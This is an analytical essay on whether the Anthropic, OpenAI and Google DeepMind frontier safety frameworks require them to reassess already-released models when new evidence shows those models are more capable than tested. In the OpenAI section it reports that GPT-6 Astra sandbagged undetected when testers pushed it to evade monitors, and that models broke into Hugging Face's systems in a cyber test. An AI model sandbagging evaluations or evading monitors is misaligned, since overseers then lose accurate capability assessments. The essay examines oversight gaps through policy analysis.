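Testing the latest model can show that older ones are below the threshold only if the latest model is below it too. After Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for what it calls the relevant models, testing the latest model could no longer show that an older one, released under lighter safeguards, was still below the threshold. The older models just under the threshold then most needed reassessment, but the six-month rule might not cover them.

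### Discretion, surprises and consequences under version 2

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. This was the only provision in version 2 that let Anthropic respond to a specific discovery before six months were up. Because the policy used the word "may", an officer who read a convincing report about an old model and decided to wait would not have broken it.

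In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic judged a model "below" a threshold if it was unlikely to reach that threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Techniques counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. Anthropic left some margin for ordinary progress, in case someone fine-tuned the model through one of its products or stole it in the months after testing. It also had its testers informally forecast how much elicitation would improve before the next round of testing, but warned that such effects were very hard to estimate.

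A determination could therefore remain correct even after the model became more dangerous than the threshold allowed. Suppose Anthropic found in March that a model was unlikely to reach the biological threshold without a surprising advance, and someone published such an advance in May. The March finding would still be true as stated, since it made an exception for surprising advances. But people could now use the model for something that called for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had not said what it would do in that case. Until the next scheduled assessment, the response would depend on the officer's discretion.

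Once a comprehensive assessment was under way, though, version 2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough below each threshold. It had to test versions of the model without safety training, account for the scaffolding and expert prompting a realistic attacker would have, and consider outside evaluations where they existed. If it could not make the case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Under the 2023 clause, by contrast, evidence had to show that the model could pass the tests. So although version 2 made it harder to get a released model reassessed, a reassessed model could lose its status on less evidence.

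If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it promised to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses, switching to a weaker model in one subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model, replace it with one below the threshold, and restore the original once the safeguards were ready. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. It expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

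Anthropic wrote these provisions for "any scenario" in which it made such a determination, and a company can only withdraw a model it has already released. The provisions would therefore apply to a reopened determination, although it was uncertain how Anthropic would come to reopen one. Existing customers had less protection from disruption than in 2023, when Anthropic planned to keep serving them with minimal extra safeguards.

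Version 2.1, of March 2025, added a commitment to reconsider the whole list of capability thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards. That would lead Anthropic to check whether it had set those thresholds correctly, but not whether an older model had crossed one.

### Risk Reports since 2026

Version 3.0 replaced the two-stage assessment with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic promises that these reports will cover all models publicly available on a given coverage date. An older model no longer drops out when a newer one is released, which makes the current policy clearer and broader than version 2 in this respect.

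The policy is less clear about how closely Anthropic must look at each model. For every model a report covers, Anthropic promises to document capability evaluations, their results and other evidence it considered, and to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. It does not promise to run new tests on old models or try the latest scaffolds on them, though it may choose to. It expects to analyse similar models together, with a justification for each grouping. A report could therefore cover a two-year-old model in a paragraph about a whole family of models, cite its original test results, and still meet the policy's terms.

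Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model between reports in two cases. One is when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. This requirement applies at deployment, so a discovery about a model already deployed does not trigger it.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. This is closer to an evidence trigger, because the 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination. But it would not normally apply to a released Claude model, even if the model counts as internally deployed because Anthropic's staff presumably use it too. Anthropic will normally have already published an analysis of that model's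 risks, so the model would have to pose greater risks than itself. One could argue that Anthropic should use its earlier estimate of the risks as the comparison, but the wording refers to the models' risks, not to estimates of them. In any case, the trigger does not cover chemical and biological weapons.

The policy mentions new evidence about past decisions only when they concern internal use of models. When Anthropic has deployed a covered model internally between two Risk Reports, it promises to discuss in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable in light of "noteworthy new information". It makes no similar promise about public releases. A few more words would have extended the promise to cover them, so the omission is hard to attribute to a lack of suitable language.

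Outside oversight does not create a commitment to reopen a determination either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy, can request an external review of a Risk Report. The reviewer might well notice that Anthropic has tested an old model poorly, but would be commenting on a report that already exists. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it has followed its main procedures. Reviewers could identify a late Risk Report, but they could not fault Anthropic for leaving a determination alone when no procedure required reopening it.

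If Anthropic concluded that a released model had crossed a threshold, its policy would prescribe fewer steps than version 2 did. For models that help novices make known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on any change to deployment. Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing development or deployment to make its models safer, but it no longer promises to withdraw a model that it cannot protect adequately. It commits to delaying development and deployment only for models that have crossed the threshold for automated research, and whether it must delay depends on what its competitors are doing.

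### How long can a finding wait?

Under version 3.0, and until July 2026, Risk Reports covered the models publicly available at the time of publication. Reports were at most six months apart, so a finding made the day after one was published would wait no more than about six months for the next. Version 3.4 allowed the coverage date to fall up to 30 days before publication, so that Anthropic's staff would not have to add very recent developments to a long document at short notice. A report may include later information, but Anthropic does not guarantee that this information will be complete.

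This change adds up to a month to the longest possible wait. For example:

1. Anthropic sets a coverage date of March 1.
2. On March 2 it learns that a released model can do much more than its assessment showed.
3. On March 31 it publishes the Risk Report, which does not have to include the finding.
4. On September 30, six months later, it publishes the next report, which does.

longest wait ≈ 30 days + 6 months ≈ 7 months

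The wait in this example is 212 days. If Anthropic published every three months instead, the longest wait would be about four months, and a finding made just before a coverage date could be published within weeks.

Anthropic can wait up to seven months after learning of a dangerous capability without breaching its policy, though it is free to act much sooner. It could, for example, tighten a filter the same day and explain the change later. But if outsiders publish a new scaffold and nobody at Anthropic tries it on an older model, Anthropic has no finding to include in its next report, and the wait has no fixed limit.

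Version 2 allowed about the same delay for the models it clearly covered, with six months for new methods to accumulate and about a month to finish the assessment. But Anthropic then had to complete a comprehensive assessment of the model, with the burden of proof on itself, whereas now it must include a discussion in a report about all its models.

### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards it had envisaged for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. On the last point, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused while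 less careful developers carried on, the world could become less safe.

Only the point about ambiguity is very relevant to released models. Biology is Anthropic's example of what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk. But passing those tests does not prove that the models are high-risk. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. In these cases Anthropic has applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

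Retesting may achieve little for a model that already has ASL-3 protections because Anthropic could not rule out the danger. Evidence that the danger is real would change the company's confidence more than its safeguards. Reopening a determination matters more for models with lighter protections and for the next threshold up, which covers novel weapons.

Anthropic could reassess a released model on its own, at modest cost compared with the security measures it was worried about, so neither politics nor the difficulty of stopping the best-resourced thieves explains why it stopped promising to do so. Its announcement did not discuss the six-month rule, so it may have regarded Risk Reports as a replacement. Whether they are a good one depends on the merits of scheduled reviews, which a later section discusses.

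### Does the California framework restore a trigger?

A duty that Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy could still exist in its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. It sets out a tiered system for evaluating capabilities and describes how Anthropic mitigates risks, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

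The announcement does not mention any commitment to reassess a released model when new evidence appears, though it is only a summary and the full framework may contain one. If a discovery did lead to a reassessment, it would most likely be through the incident procedures. If an attacker used Claude to cause serious damage, Anthropic would presumably have to investigate, and might learn that it had underestimated the model. A paper describing a better scaffold is much less likely to count as an incident.

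The compliance framework does matter for evidence about hacking, because the voluntary policy has no hacking threshold. Version 2 of the policy listed cyber operations as an ability that needed further investigation but set no threshold, and none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about cyberattacks. If a customer discovered that an old Claude model could break into well-defended networks, Anthropic would have no cyber determination to reopen under the voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, so it would be the more natural place to deal with the discovery.

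Anthropic's proposals for a federal law suggest how it thinks about system cards, which summarise a model's tests and safeguards. It wants developers to publish them when they deploy a model and to update them "if models are substantially modified". Under this part of the proposal, a developer that learned something alarming about an unmodified model would not have to update its system card.

### Better elicitation, new scaffolding and user discovery

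The table shows how each of the policy's three generations applies to a released model that Anthropic has judged to be below a threshold and has not changed since.

| New evidence | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 to 2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | Halt to new customers once it is apparent that the model can pass the tests and safeguards are not ready | Comprehensive assessment after six months, clearly only for the last model assessed; sooner at the officer's discretion | Discussion in the next Risk Report |
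| New scaffolding | The same, if somebody tests the model with the scaffold | The same, with scaffolding named in a footnote | Discussion in the next Risk Report, if Anthropic knows the effect on the model |
| User discovery | The same, once Anthropic accepts the evidence | No trigger of its own; officer's discretion | No trigger of its own; discussion in the next Risk Report |

Anthropic's current policy does not commit the company to reopening a determination when better elicitation reveals that a model is more capable than earlier tests showed. If Anthropic's own researchers found that an old model could troubleshoot laboratory work after all, it would be hard for them to leave this out of the next Risk Report, because the company has promised to be candid and to discuss the evidence it considered. The finding should therefore eventually reach the people who decide whether Anthropic has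 crossed a threshold, but their only deadline for acting on it would be the date of the report.

The policy's commitments are weakest for new scaffolding. Version 2 required a comprehensive assessment of the models it covered once some time had passed, because scaffolds had probably improved by then. Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to discuss the old model every few months, but not to test it with new scaffolds, so Anthropic could keep publishing the same outdated conclusion in good faith.

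When users discover a dangerous capability, Anthropic is more likely to hear about it quickly than in any other case, through its bug bounties and threat intelligence. Such a report will probably lead to a patch, but version 3.4 doesn't require whoever fixes the jailbreak to pass the output to the people who assess capabilities. In 2023, Anthropic would have had to stop selling the model to new customers if the output showed that the model could pass the tests and if the next level's safeguards weren't ready. Today it can fix the jailbreak, keep selling the model and leave the determination unchanged until the next Risk Report.

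## Does OpenAI's policy commit to reopening a determination?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not commit the company to reopening a capability determination about a released model that has not changed. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are failing, but it does not promise to review a determination if it finds evidence that a model is more capable than it thought. The framework's first version, from 2023, came closer to making that promise. So does the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for regulators, which calls for a new risk assessment after some discoveries about models sold in Europe.

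### Better tests for the next model

In section 3.1 of version 2, OpenAI explains how it tries to measure everything an attacker could get out of a model. It tests a variant that almost never refuses, at the most capable settings and with the best scaffolds available at the time. If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound and promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed."

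"Evaluations" here almost certainly means the tests. That would be a promise to reopen determinations only if the word meant OpenAI's conclusions about its models. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI divides its capability evaluations into scalable evaluations, which are automated tests with a warning score fixed in advance, and deep dives, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. It calls its judgements "assessments" and "determinations".

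Suppose OpenAI releases a model in March and learns in September of a scaffold that makes models much better at hacking. Under section 3.1, OpenAI should consider adding the scaffold to its tests. If it does, it will test its next model with the scaffold, but it doesn't have to retest the March model.

OpenAI may still run new tests on a released model for comparison. To assess Astra, it built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It also ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it had judged to be at High, and Sol did much worse than Astra. Testing a new model can therefore also produce new evidence about a released one. But OpenAI may not try to elicit the older model's full capabilities in a comparison run, and it has not committed to making such runs.

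For the March model, OpenAI relies on a safety buffer. It writes that its assessments account for uncertainty about later elicitation, but it gives no figure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, wrote of the first version that testers have to assume others can go beyond what the testers can demonstrate, and should set thresholds accordingly. OpenAI may well do this. Anthropic's sixfold buffer of 2023 was hard to verify, but outsiders could compare it with the measured gain from a new technique, which they can't do for OpenAI's models without a figure.

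A determination can also be wrong because the model deliberately underperformed in its evaluations, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI may respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or by assuming a conservatively high score. When testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could sandbag without being detected. If OpenAI learned after release that a model had sandbagged in the evaluations behind its determination, the determination would lose much of its support, but the framework contains no instruction to redo it.

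### Does an outsider's scaffold count as a deployment?

In section 3.2, OpenAI applies the framework to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. It gives four examples:

1. Every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally.
2. Any agentic system, meaning one that acts on its own over many steps, that substantially advances the frontier of capability. This includes important agents that only OpenAI's staff use.
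3. Any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model that makes its Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable." OpenAI mentions enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features.
4. Incremental updates, and distilled models (usually smaller models trained on a larger one's output), that turn out to be unexpectedly more capable.

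This is a deployment trigger. The third example is the most likely to cover an unchanged model, so coverage of such a model depends largely on whether an outsider's scaffold can change its "deployment conditions".

It arguably can, because a good scaffold gives the model tools and lets it work for longer, as a new product feature might, and can make a Capabilities Report just as outdated. OpenAI also presents the four items as examples, so others may qualify.

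The argument against is stronger. These are examples of new or updated deployments, and OpenAI has not deployed or updated anything when somebody else publishes a program that calls its model. OpenAI itself enables fine-tuning, releases weights and adds features. On this reading, what OpenAI must do depends on who supplies the software. It would have to consider whether the old Capabilities Report still applied if it built the scaffold into ChatGPT, but not if a stranger put the same scaffold online and thousands of people used it with the same model.

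The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It could call for a new report if it decided that a popular scaffold had changed a model's deployment conditions, but OpenAI gives it no criteria for deciding this. Better elicitation and user discoveries fit section 3.2 even less well, because a customer who finds a clever prompt has not changed the deployment.

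Under a footnote to the fourth example, a mistake about one model could also carry over to others. When OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has determined to be below High, the new model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has significantly increased. If testers missed that the original was above the threshold, a compressed copy would ordinarily be treated as below it too, because the copy is no more capable than the original.

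### A determination with no expiry date

Under Section 3.3, OpenAI runs the scalable evaluations "prior to deployment" and compiles the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a deep dive. If the scores stayed below the warning levels, the group may conclude that the model is below the High threshold and "recommend no further action." OpenAI sets no date for reassessing the model and has no equivalent of Anthropic's former six-month rule or current Risk Reports.

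OpenAI mentions "periodic deeper dives" in the policy's introduction, but it gives no interval for them, and their purpose is to check that the automated tests work. A deep dive that exposed a faulty test would cast doubt on every determination that had relied on that test. OpenAI does not explain what it would do about those determinations.

The best argument for a duty to act on new capability evidence is the opening of section 4, under which OpenAI will start work on safeguards if a covered system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold," even without a formal determination. The section does not expressly limit this to unreleased models. If a researcher showed that a released model could probably guide a novice through making a pathogen, one could argue that the model now appears likely to cross the biological threshold.

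However, the sentence refers to a formal determination that OpenAI has "not yet" made, which suggests it covers models awaiting their first determination. Even on the generous reading, OpenAI would only have to start work on safeguards, not repeat the determination or finish the safeguards by a particular date.

OpenAI requires models at High to have adequate safeguards before deployment, but it is too late to meet that condition if a reopened determination places a released model at High. OpenAI also does not specify whether it would then withdraw the model, restrict it or keep selling it while it built the safeguards. Under OpenAI's general guidance, the Safety Advisory Group should recommend actions that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which suggests that withdrawal would be rare.

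The framework is more definite about Critical models, because its requirements for them do not depend on deployment. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. If a released model were later found to be Critical, a literal reading could require OpenAI to stop developing it while customers continued to use it. OpenAI presumably would not let that happen, but it would have to decide how to respond at the time.

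### The stronger clause on safeguards

At the end of section 4.2, OpenAI commits to act if it finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected. It will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Evidence from anyone can trigger this process. The policy's sections on capabilities contain no similar commitment.

Suppose an outside tester sends OpenAI two reports. The first describes a jailbreak that defeats the biological filters on a model at High. OpenAI has to check the report and, if the jailbreak works, review the filters. The second shows that another model, which OpenAI judged to be below High, can talk a novice through a laboratory step that its testers thought was beyond it. The framework does not require OpenAI to follow up on the second report, even though it may be the more worrying one, since this model might not have strong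 filters.

A review of safeguards might lead OpenAI to reconsider a model's capabilities, because a more capable model may need better safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers how capable the model is, how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and what risk comparable models from other companies already create. But the group takes the capability level from the Capabilities Report, so it could test the safeguards thoroughly and still rely on an outdated report. The clause is also least useful for a model below High, because OpenAI may never have written a Safeguards Report for it and so may have nothing to review.

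The clause has limits even for safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions, argues that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment." A review under section 4.2 has the same weakness, because OpenAI can conclude that the risk is "sufficiently" low without meeting a numerical standard. Requiring OpenAI to investigate still has some value, even if the standard for its conclusion is vague.

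OpenAI does not explain why it treats the two kinds of evidence differently. One plausible reason is that safeguard failures are easier to recognise. A filter either blocks a request or lets it through, but it can take an expert to tell whether the resulting advice would help anyone. OpenAI also plans to receive evidence about safeguards after release. The measures it suggests for their effectiveness include the number of jailbreaks it learns of through monitoring and user reports, and how quickly it patches them.

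Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to review its list of dangerous areas periodically or "when we learn significant new information." Such a review could lead it to track nuclear risks more closely. OpenAI has therefore committed to reviewing the dangers it tracks and the safeguards it uses in response to new evidence, but not its judgement of how capable a particular model is.

### Who could reopen a determination?

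OpenAI's leadership and board can revisit a decision. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions and can act without the Safety Advisory Group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's policy also has a fast track for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. Its example is "a change in our understanding of model safety" that needs an urgent response, which would describe many discoveries made after release. The company "can request" that the Safety Advisory Group process a report urgently, and the group's chair should work with OpenAI's leadership on any immediate reaction. However, the fast track doesn't require anyone to write a report in the first place.

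An employee who thought an old determination was wrong could raise a concern, since OpenAI invites concerns about how it implements the framework as well as about violations. But OpenAI promises to track and investigate only possible noncompliance. Not reopening an old determination does not breach the framework, so OpenAI might not have to investigate the concern.

OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year. It could then change the thresholds or add a duty to reopen determinations, but the review does not cover past determinations.

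### The Scorecard of 2023

OpenAI's first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), handled new evidence differently. OpenAI planned to keep a Scorecard of its current level of risk, before and after mitigations, from low to critical in cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The Scorecard was to be "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated)", with the Preparedness team revising it to reflect the latest research and findings, including misuse that OpenAI had observed and the results of outsiders' red-teaming.

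OpenAI also promised to run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, "before, during, and after training," including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The Preparedness team would report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board, although any of them could change the frequency.

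All three kinds of discovery could therefore affect the Scorecard. OpenAI's template based the risk levels on the "best known capability elicitation techniques", so a better technique could raise them. A new scaffold would count as recent research. OpenAI would learn of users' discoveries by monitoring misuse, which it said would give it a better picture of its deployed models. A monthly report is also much more frequent than anything Anthropic has promised for released models.

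It is unclear whether the commitment applied to each model, which is one reason it was weaker than it looks. OpenAI described the Scorecard as tracking "our current pre-mitigation model risk", and the template had one entry for each area of risk, with no model names. If the Scorecard recorded only the highest risk from any of OpenAI's models, a discovery about an older model would often not have changed it.

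OpenAI's example also focuses on the next model. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique and now forecasts that cyber risk will reach critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. The team asks for the fast track, the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops training the new model until it has mitigations in place. Customers could presumably use the same technique on models OpenAI had already released, but the example does not mention testing those.

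The policy was also unclear about what would happen to a released model that received a higher score. OpenAI wrote that if a model reached high risk before mitigations, it would "not continue with deployment of that model" until mitigations had brought the risk down to medium. This could mean withdrawing the model from sale. But OpenAI used almost the same words in another example about a newly trained model, where they can only mean delaying the launch.

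Version 2 replaced the Scorecard with Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports for particular deployments. The change made it clearer which model a determination was about but removed the regular updates. OpenAI describes the new reports in its list of key changes without mentioning the end of the Scorecard, the monthly reports or the continual evaluations. It does explain that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. That is a good reason to automate testing for new models, but automated tests also make it easier to retest old ones.

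### A duty to reassess under the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework contains three provisions that could affect a released model.

| Provision | Models | What sets it off | What OpenAI promises |
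|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report update | Those subject to the EU AI Act | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks is "materially undermined" | A risk assessment, then an update "as appropriate" |
| Six-monthly check | The most capable frontier models | The calendar | A decision on whether to update the report, with three exceptions |
| "Light touch" evaluations | Any covered model | For example, reason to believe that the model's risks may have materially changed | Nothing firm; OpenAI "may" run them |

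A Model Report records how OpenAI assessed and mitigated a model's risks. The duty to update it is a real evidence trigger. OpenAI says it will update the report after completing a systemic risk assessment, so it has to carry out the assessment first. It uses these assessments to decide which of its risk tiers a model has reached. The middle and top tiers for biological and chemical weapons match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, and the top tier for cyberattacks also matches a threshold in the framework. If OpenAI moved a model up to one of these tiers, it could hardly claim that the model was still below the matching threshold. In these areas, the duty to update the report can amount to a duty to reopen a determination.

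OpenAI gives three examples of what might trigger the duty. The first is a material change in capabilities through further post-training, which does not apply to an unchanged model. The second is a material increase in risk from the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's own systems. The third is a serious incident. None is simply the discovery that the model was more capable than OpenAI had thought. An outsider's scaffold might count as a change in the model's "use" under the second example, although the rest of that example is about OpenAI's own systems.

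The general wording is broad enough to cover other discoveries. OpenAI also promises to document why it considers each model's risks acceptable, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. If those conditions included the release of a public scaffold that lets the model attack hardened networks, OpenAI would find it hard to ignore such a release. It could more easily argue that nothing had changed if it had listed only further training and serious incidents.

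The duty applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act, which excludes models that OpenAI does not place on the European market. OpenAI makes no similar promise to update the reports it publishes under California's law. The limit probably matters less for its main products, because the findings of a reassessment required by EU law would also be true of the same model outside Europe.

### Exceptions to the six-monthly check

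The six-monthly check is a scheduled review, and its exceptions leave little of it for an unchanged model. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- OpenAI considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU code's rules for comparing models.

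Taken literally, the first exception could excuse every unmodified model, because a model's capabilities have not changed if it could always do something and testers only found out later. OpenAI could instead count what people can now get the model to do, and its reference to capabilities that "may emerge in real world use and misuse" gives that reading some support. On either reading, OpenAI would have to test the model again to be confident that the exception applied, but it does not promise to do so.

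The second exception could apply often. If OpenAI released a more capable model every three months, a check on a random date would have about a one-in-three chance of falling in the month before a release. OpenAI could then skip the update and keep selling the older model. By the next check, six months later, that model might no longer be one of its most capable, so the check would not cover it.

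These exceptions most likely apply only to the six-monthly check, because OpenAI lists them directly after it. If they also applied to the evidence trigger, OpenAI could ignore a serious discovery if a new model was three weeks away.

### Optional tests

The light-touch evaluations are the closest thing in either document to a procedure for an unexpected finding. OpenAI could use them when it had reason to believe that a model's risks had changed, to decide whether the model needed more mitigations or an updated report. The trouble is that they are optional and the firm duty may depend on them. For example:

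1. A researcher publishes a scaffold that greatly improves several companies' models at hacking.
2. OpenAI may run a light-touch evaluation of its older models with the scaffold.
3. If the results give it reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks is materially undermined, it must complete a risk assessment.

If OpenAI skips the second step, it may never have the grounds that would require it to take the third. A very strong outside report could provide those grounds directly, but a general paper about scaffolds usually would not.

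Incidents are more likely to lead to a reassessment. OpenAI says it looks for them through monitoring, user feedback, employees, regulators and the press, and that its investigations determine the root cause. If the cause were an ability that its testers had missed, OpenAI would have good evidence that its determination was wrong.

The governance framework is less useful for AI self-improvement, the third area in the Preparedness Framework. In the governance framework, OpenAI treats self-improvement as part of loss of control and uses tiers that combine a model's skill with its ability to evade monitoring. A released model that proved as useful as a mid-career research engineer would reach High under the Preparedness Framework but might not move up a tier in the governance framework.

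### No new version since August

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its policy, after a cyber test in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It said the new version would combine its safeguards for training and deployment, but gave no date. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. These practices concern training, and OpenAI was still working on a framework for them.

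In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level while version 2 was still in force. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training through deployment, including sandboxing, monitoring and incident response. OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Wider monitoring makes the company more likely to notice when a customer gets a released model to do something its testers missed.

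### How firm is the commitment for each kind of discovery?

In response to better elicitation, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI only to improving its tests. The governance framework requires a new risk assessment if the discovery is serious enough to undermine OpenAI's basis for accepting the model's risk. Suppose OpenAI's researchers found that a model sold in Europe with light safeguards could troubleshoot a novice's work on a pathogen. OpenAI would have accepted the risk because it believed the model couldn't do this, so it is hard to see how that basis could still hold. OpenAI would have to complete the new assessment, but neither document sets a deadline. If the model already had safeguards suitable for High capability, OpenAI could more easily argue that its basis still held.

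The commitment is weakest for new scaffolding. OpenAI has promised to track new techniques, so it should know about an important scaffold, but it has not promised to test its older models with that scaffold. It has a clear reason to revisit an old Capabilities Report only when it adds the scaffold to one of its own products.

OpenAI's response to a user's discovery depends on what the user found. If a user jailbreaks a model at High, OpenAI must review the safeguards. OpenAI also lists a serious incident involving a model sold in Europe as an example of when it would reassess the risks. But if a researcher reports that a model below High is more dangerous than OpenAI thought, OpenAI would have to reassess the model only if the EU AI Act applied to it and the report gave reasonable grounds to believe that the earlier determination no longer held.

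## Does Google DeepMind's policy commit to reopening a determination?

Google DeepMind promises to assess each new frontier model before releasing it, and to consider another assessment before releasing a later version. It does not promise to reassess an unchanged version. If a model reaches what the company calls an alert threshold, the company must work out how near the model is to a dangerous level, and this rule makes no exception for released models. But the company would normally have to retest an old model to learn that it had reached the threshold, and it has not promised to do that.

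The current policy is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which calls the company Google rather than Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second document, written for regulators, that might contain a firmer duty to reassess models. Google does not appear to have such a document, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI.

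### Assessment before the first release

Google manages a model's risks in five stages: it identifies the risks, assesses how dangerous the model would be without protections, adds mitigations, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether to accept it. It carries out this process "as appropriate" on various versions of a model, "both before and after deployment." Because "as appropriate" leaves the timing to Google, any firm duty has to come from the more specific rules.

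Google makes its capability determination in the second stage, through a "critical capability assessment" that compares the model with the Critical Capability Levels and the lower Tracked Capability Levels. Google promises to do this assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the risk.

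If the assessment places a model below every level, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because such a model should not have the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. That reasoning fails if the testers missed such an ability, but Google sets no date on which the determination expires or is due for review.

### The test for later versions

Before releasing a later version of a model, Google requires another critical capability assessment only if two conditions are met. The new version must have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and Google must believe that the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. The quoted wording appears to come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

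When Google finishes a round of post-training, it checks for an increase by comparing the new version with the last one that had a critical capability assessment. It considers factors such as the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.

The last version that Google fully assessed is a good baseline because small improvements can add up. If Google compared each version only with the one before, a model could improve by 3 points five times in a row without any single step looking material. The fifth version would be 15 points better than the last one Google fully assessed.

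Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so the product name does not determine which rule applies. Google published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the arrival of another Gemini 4 model on October 28. If Carbon came from the same foundational run as Argon, Google could decide under the two-part test whether Carbon needed a new critical capability assessment. If it came from a different run, Google would have to assess it as a new model. Neither rule would require Google to reassess Argon.

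### Can an unchanged model meet the test?

On the ordinary reading, the test can't apply to an unchanged model. It applies when Google deploys a "subsequent version", and an unchanged model has none. Google looks for an increase after a post-training run, and there has been no run. It would also be comparing the model with itself, since the comparison is with the last version assessed.

The policy can arguably be read more broadly. The glossary describes these checks as "typically" following a training run and as "primarily" about updated versions, so it doesn't rule out other uses. A capability could also count as new if nobody knew about it before. Google says, too, that it manages risks after deployment as well as before.

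The last point is weaker than it sounds because Google treats all versions from one training run as the same model. "After deployment" can therefore mean the period when version 1 is on sale and Google is preparing version 2. The other points show that Google could use the test on an unchanged model, but not that it must.

Under this test, Google could leave a mistaken determination in place even after its own testers have uncovered the mistake. Suppose that in March version 1 of a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and Google judges it to be below the cyber threshold. In September Google tests version 2 with a better scaffold, and it solves 60%. A careful tester would also run version 1 with the new scaffold, to compare like with like, and might find that it now solves 58%. The improvement from version 1 to version 2 is then only 2 points rather than 20, so Google could reasonably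 decide that version 2 needs no further assessment. But customers have been using version 1 since March, and it can do far more than Google assumed when it made the determination.

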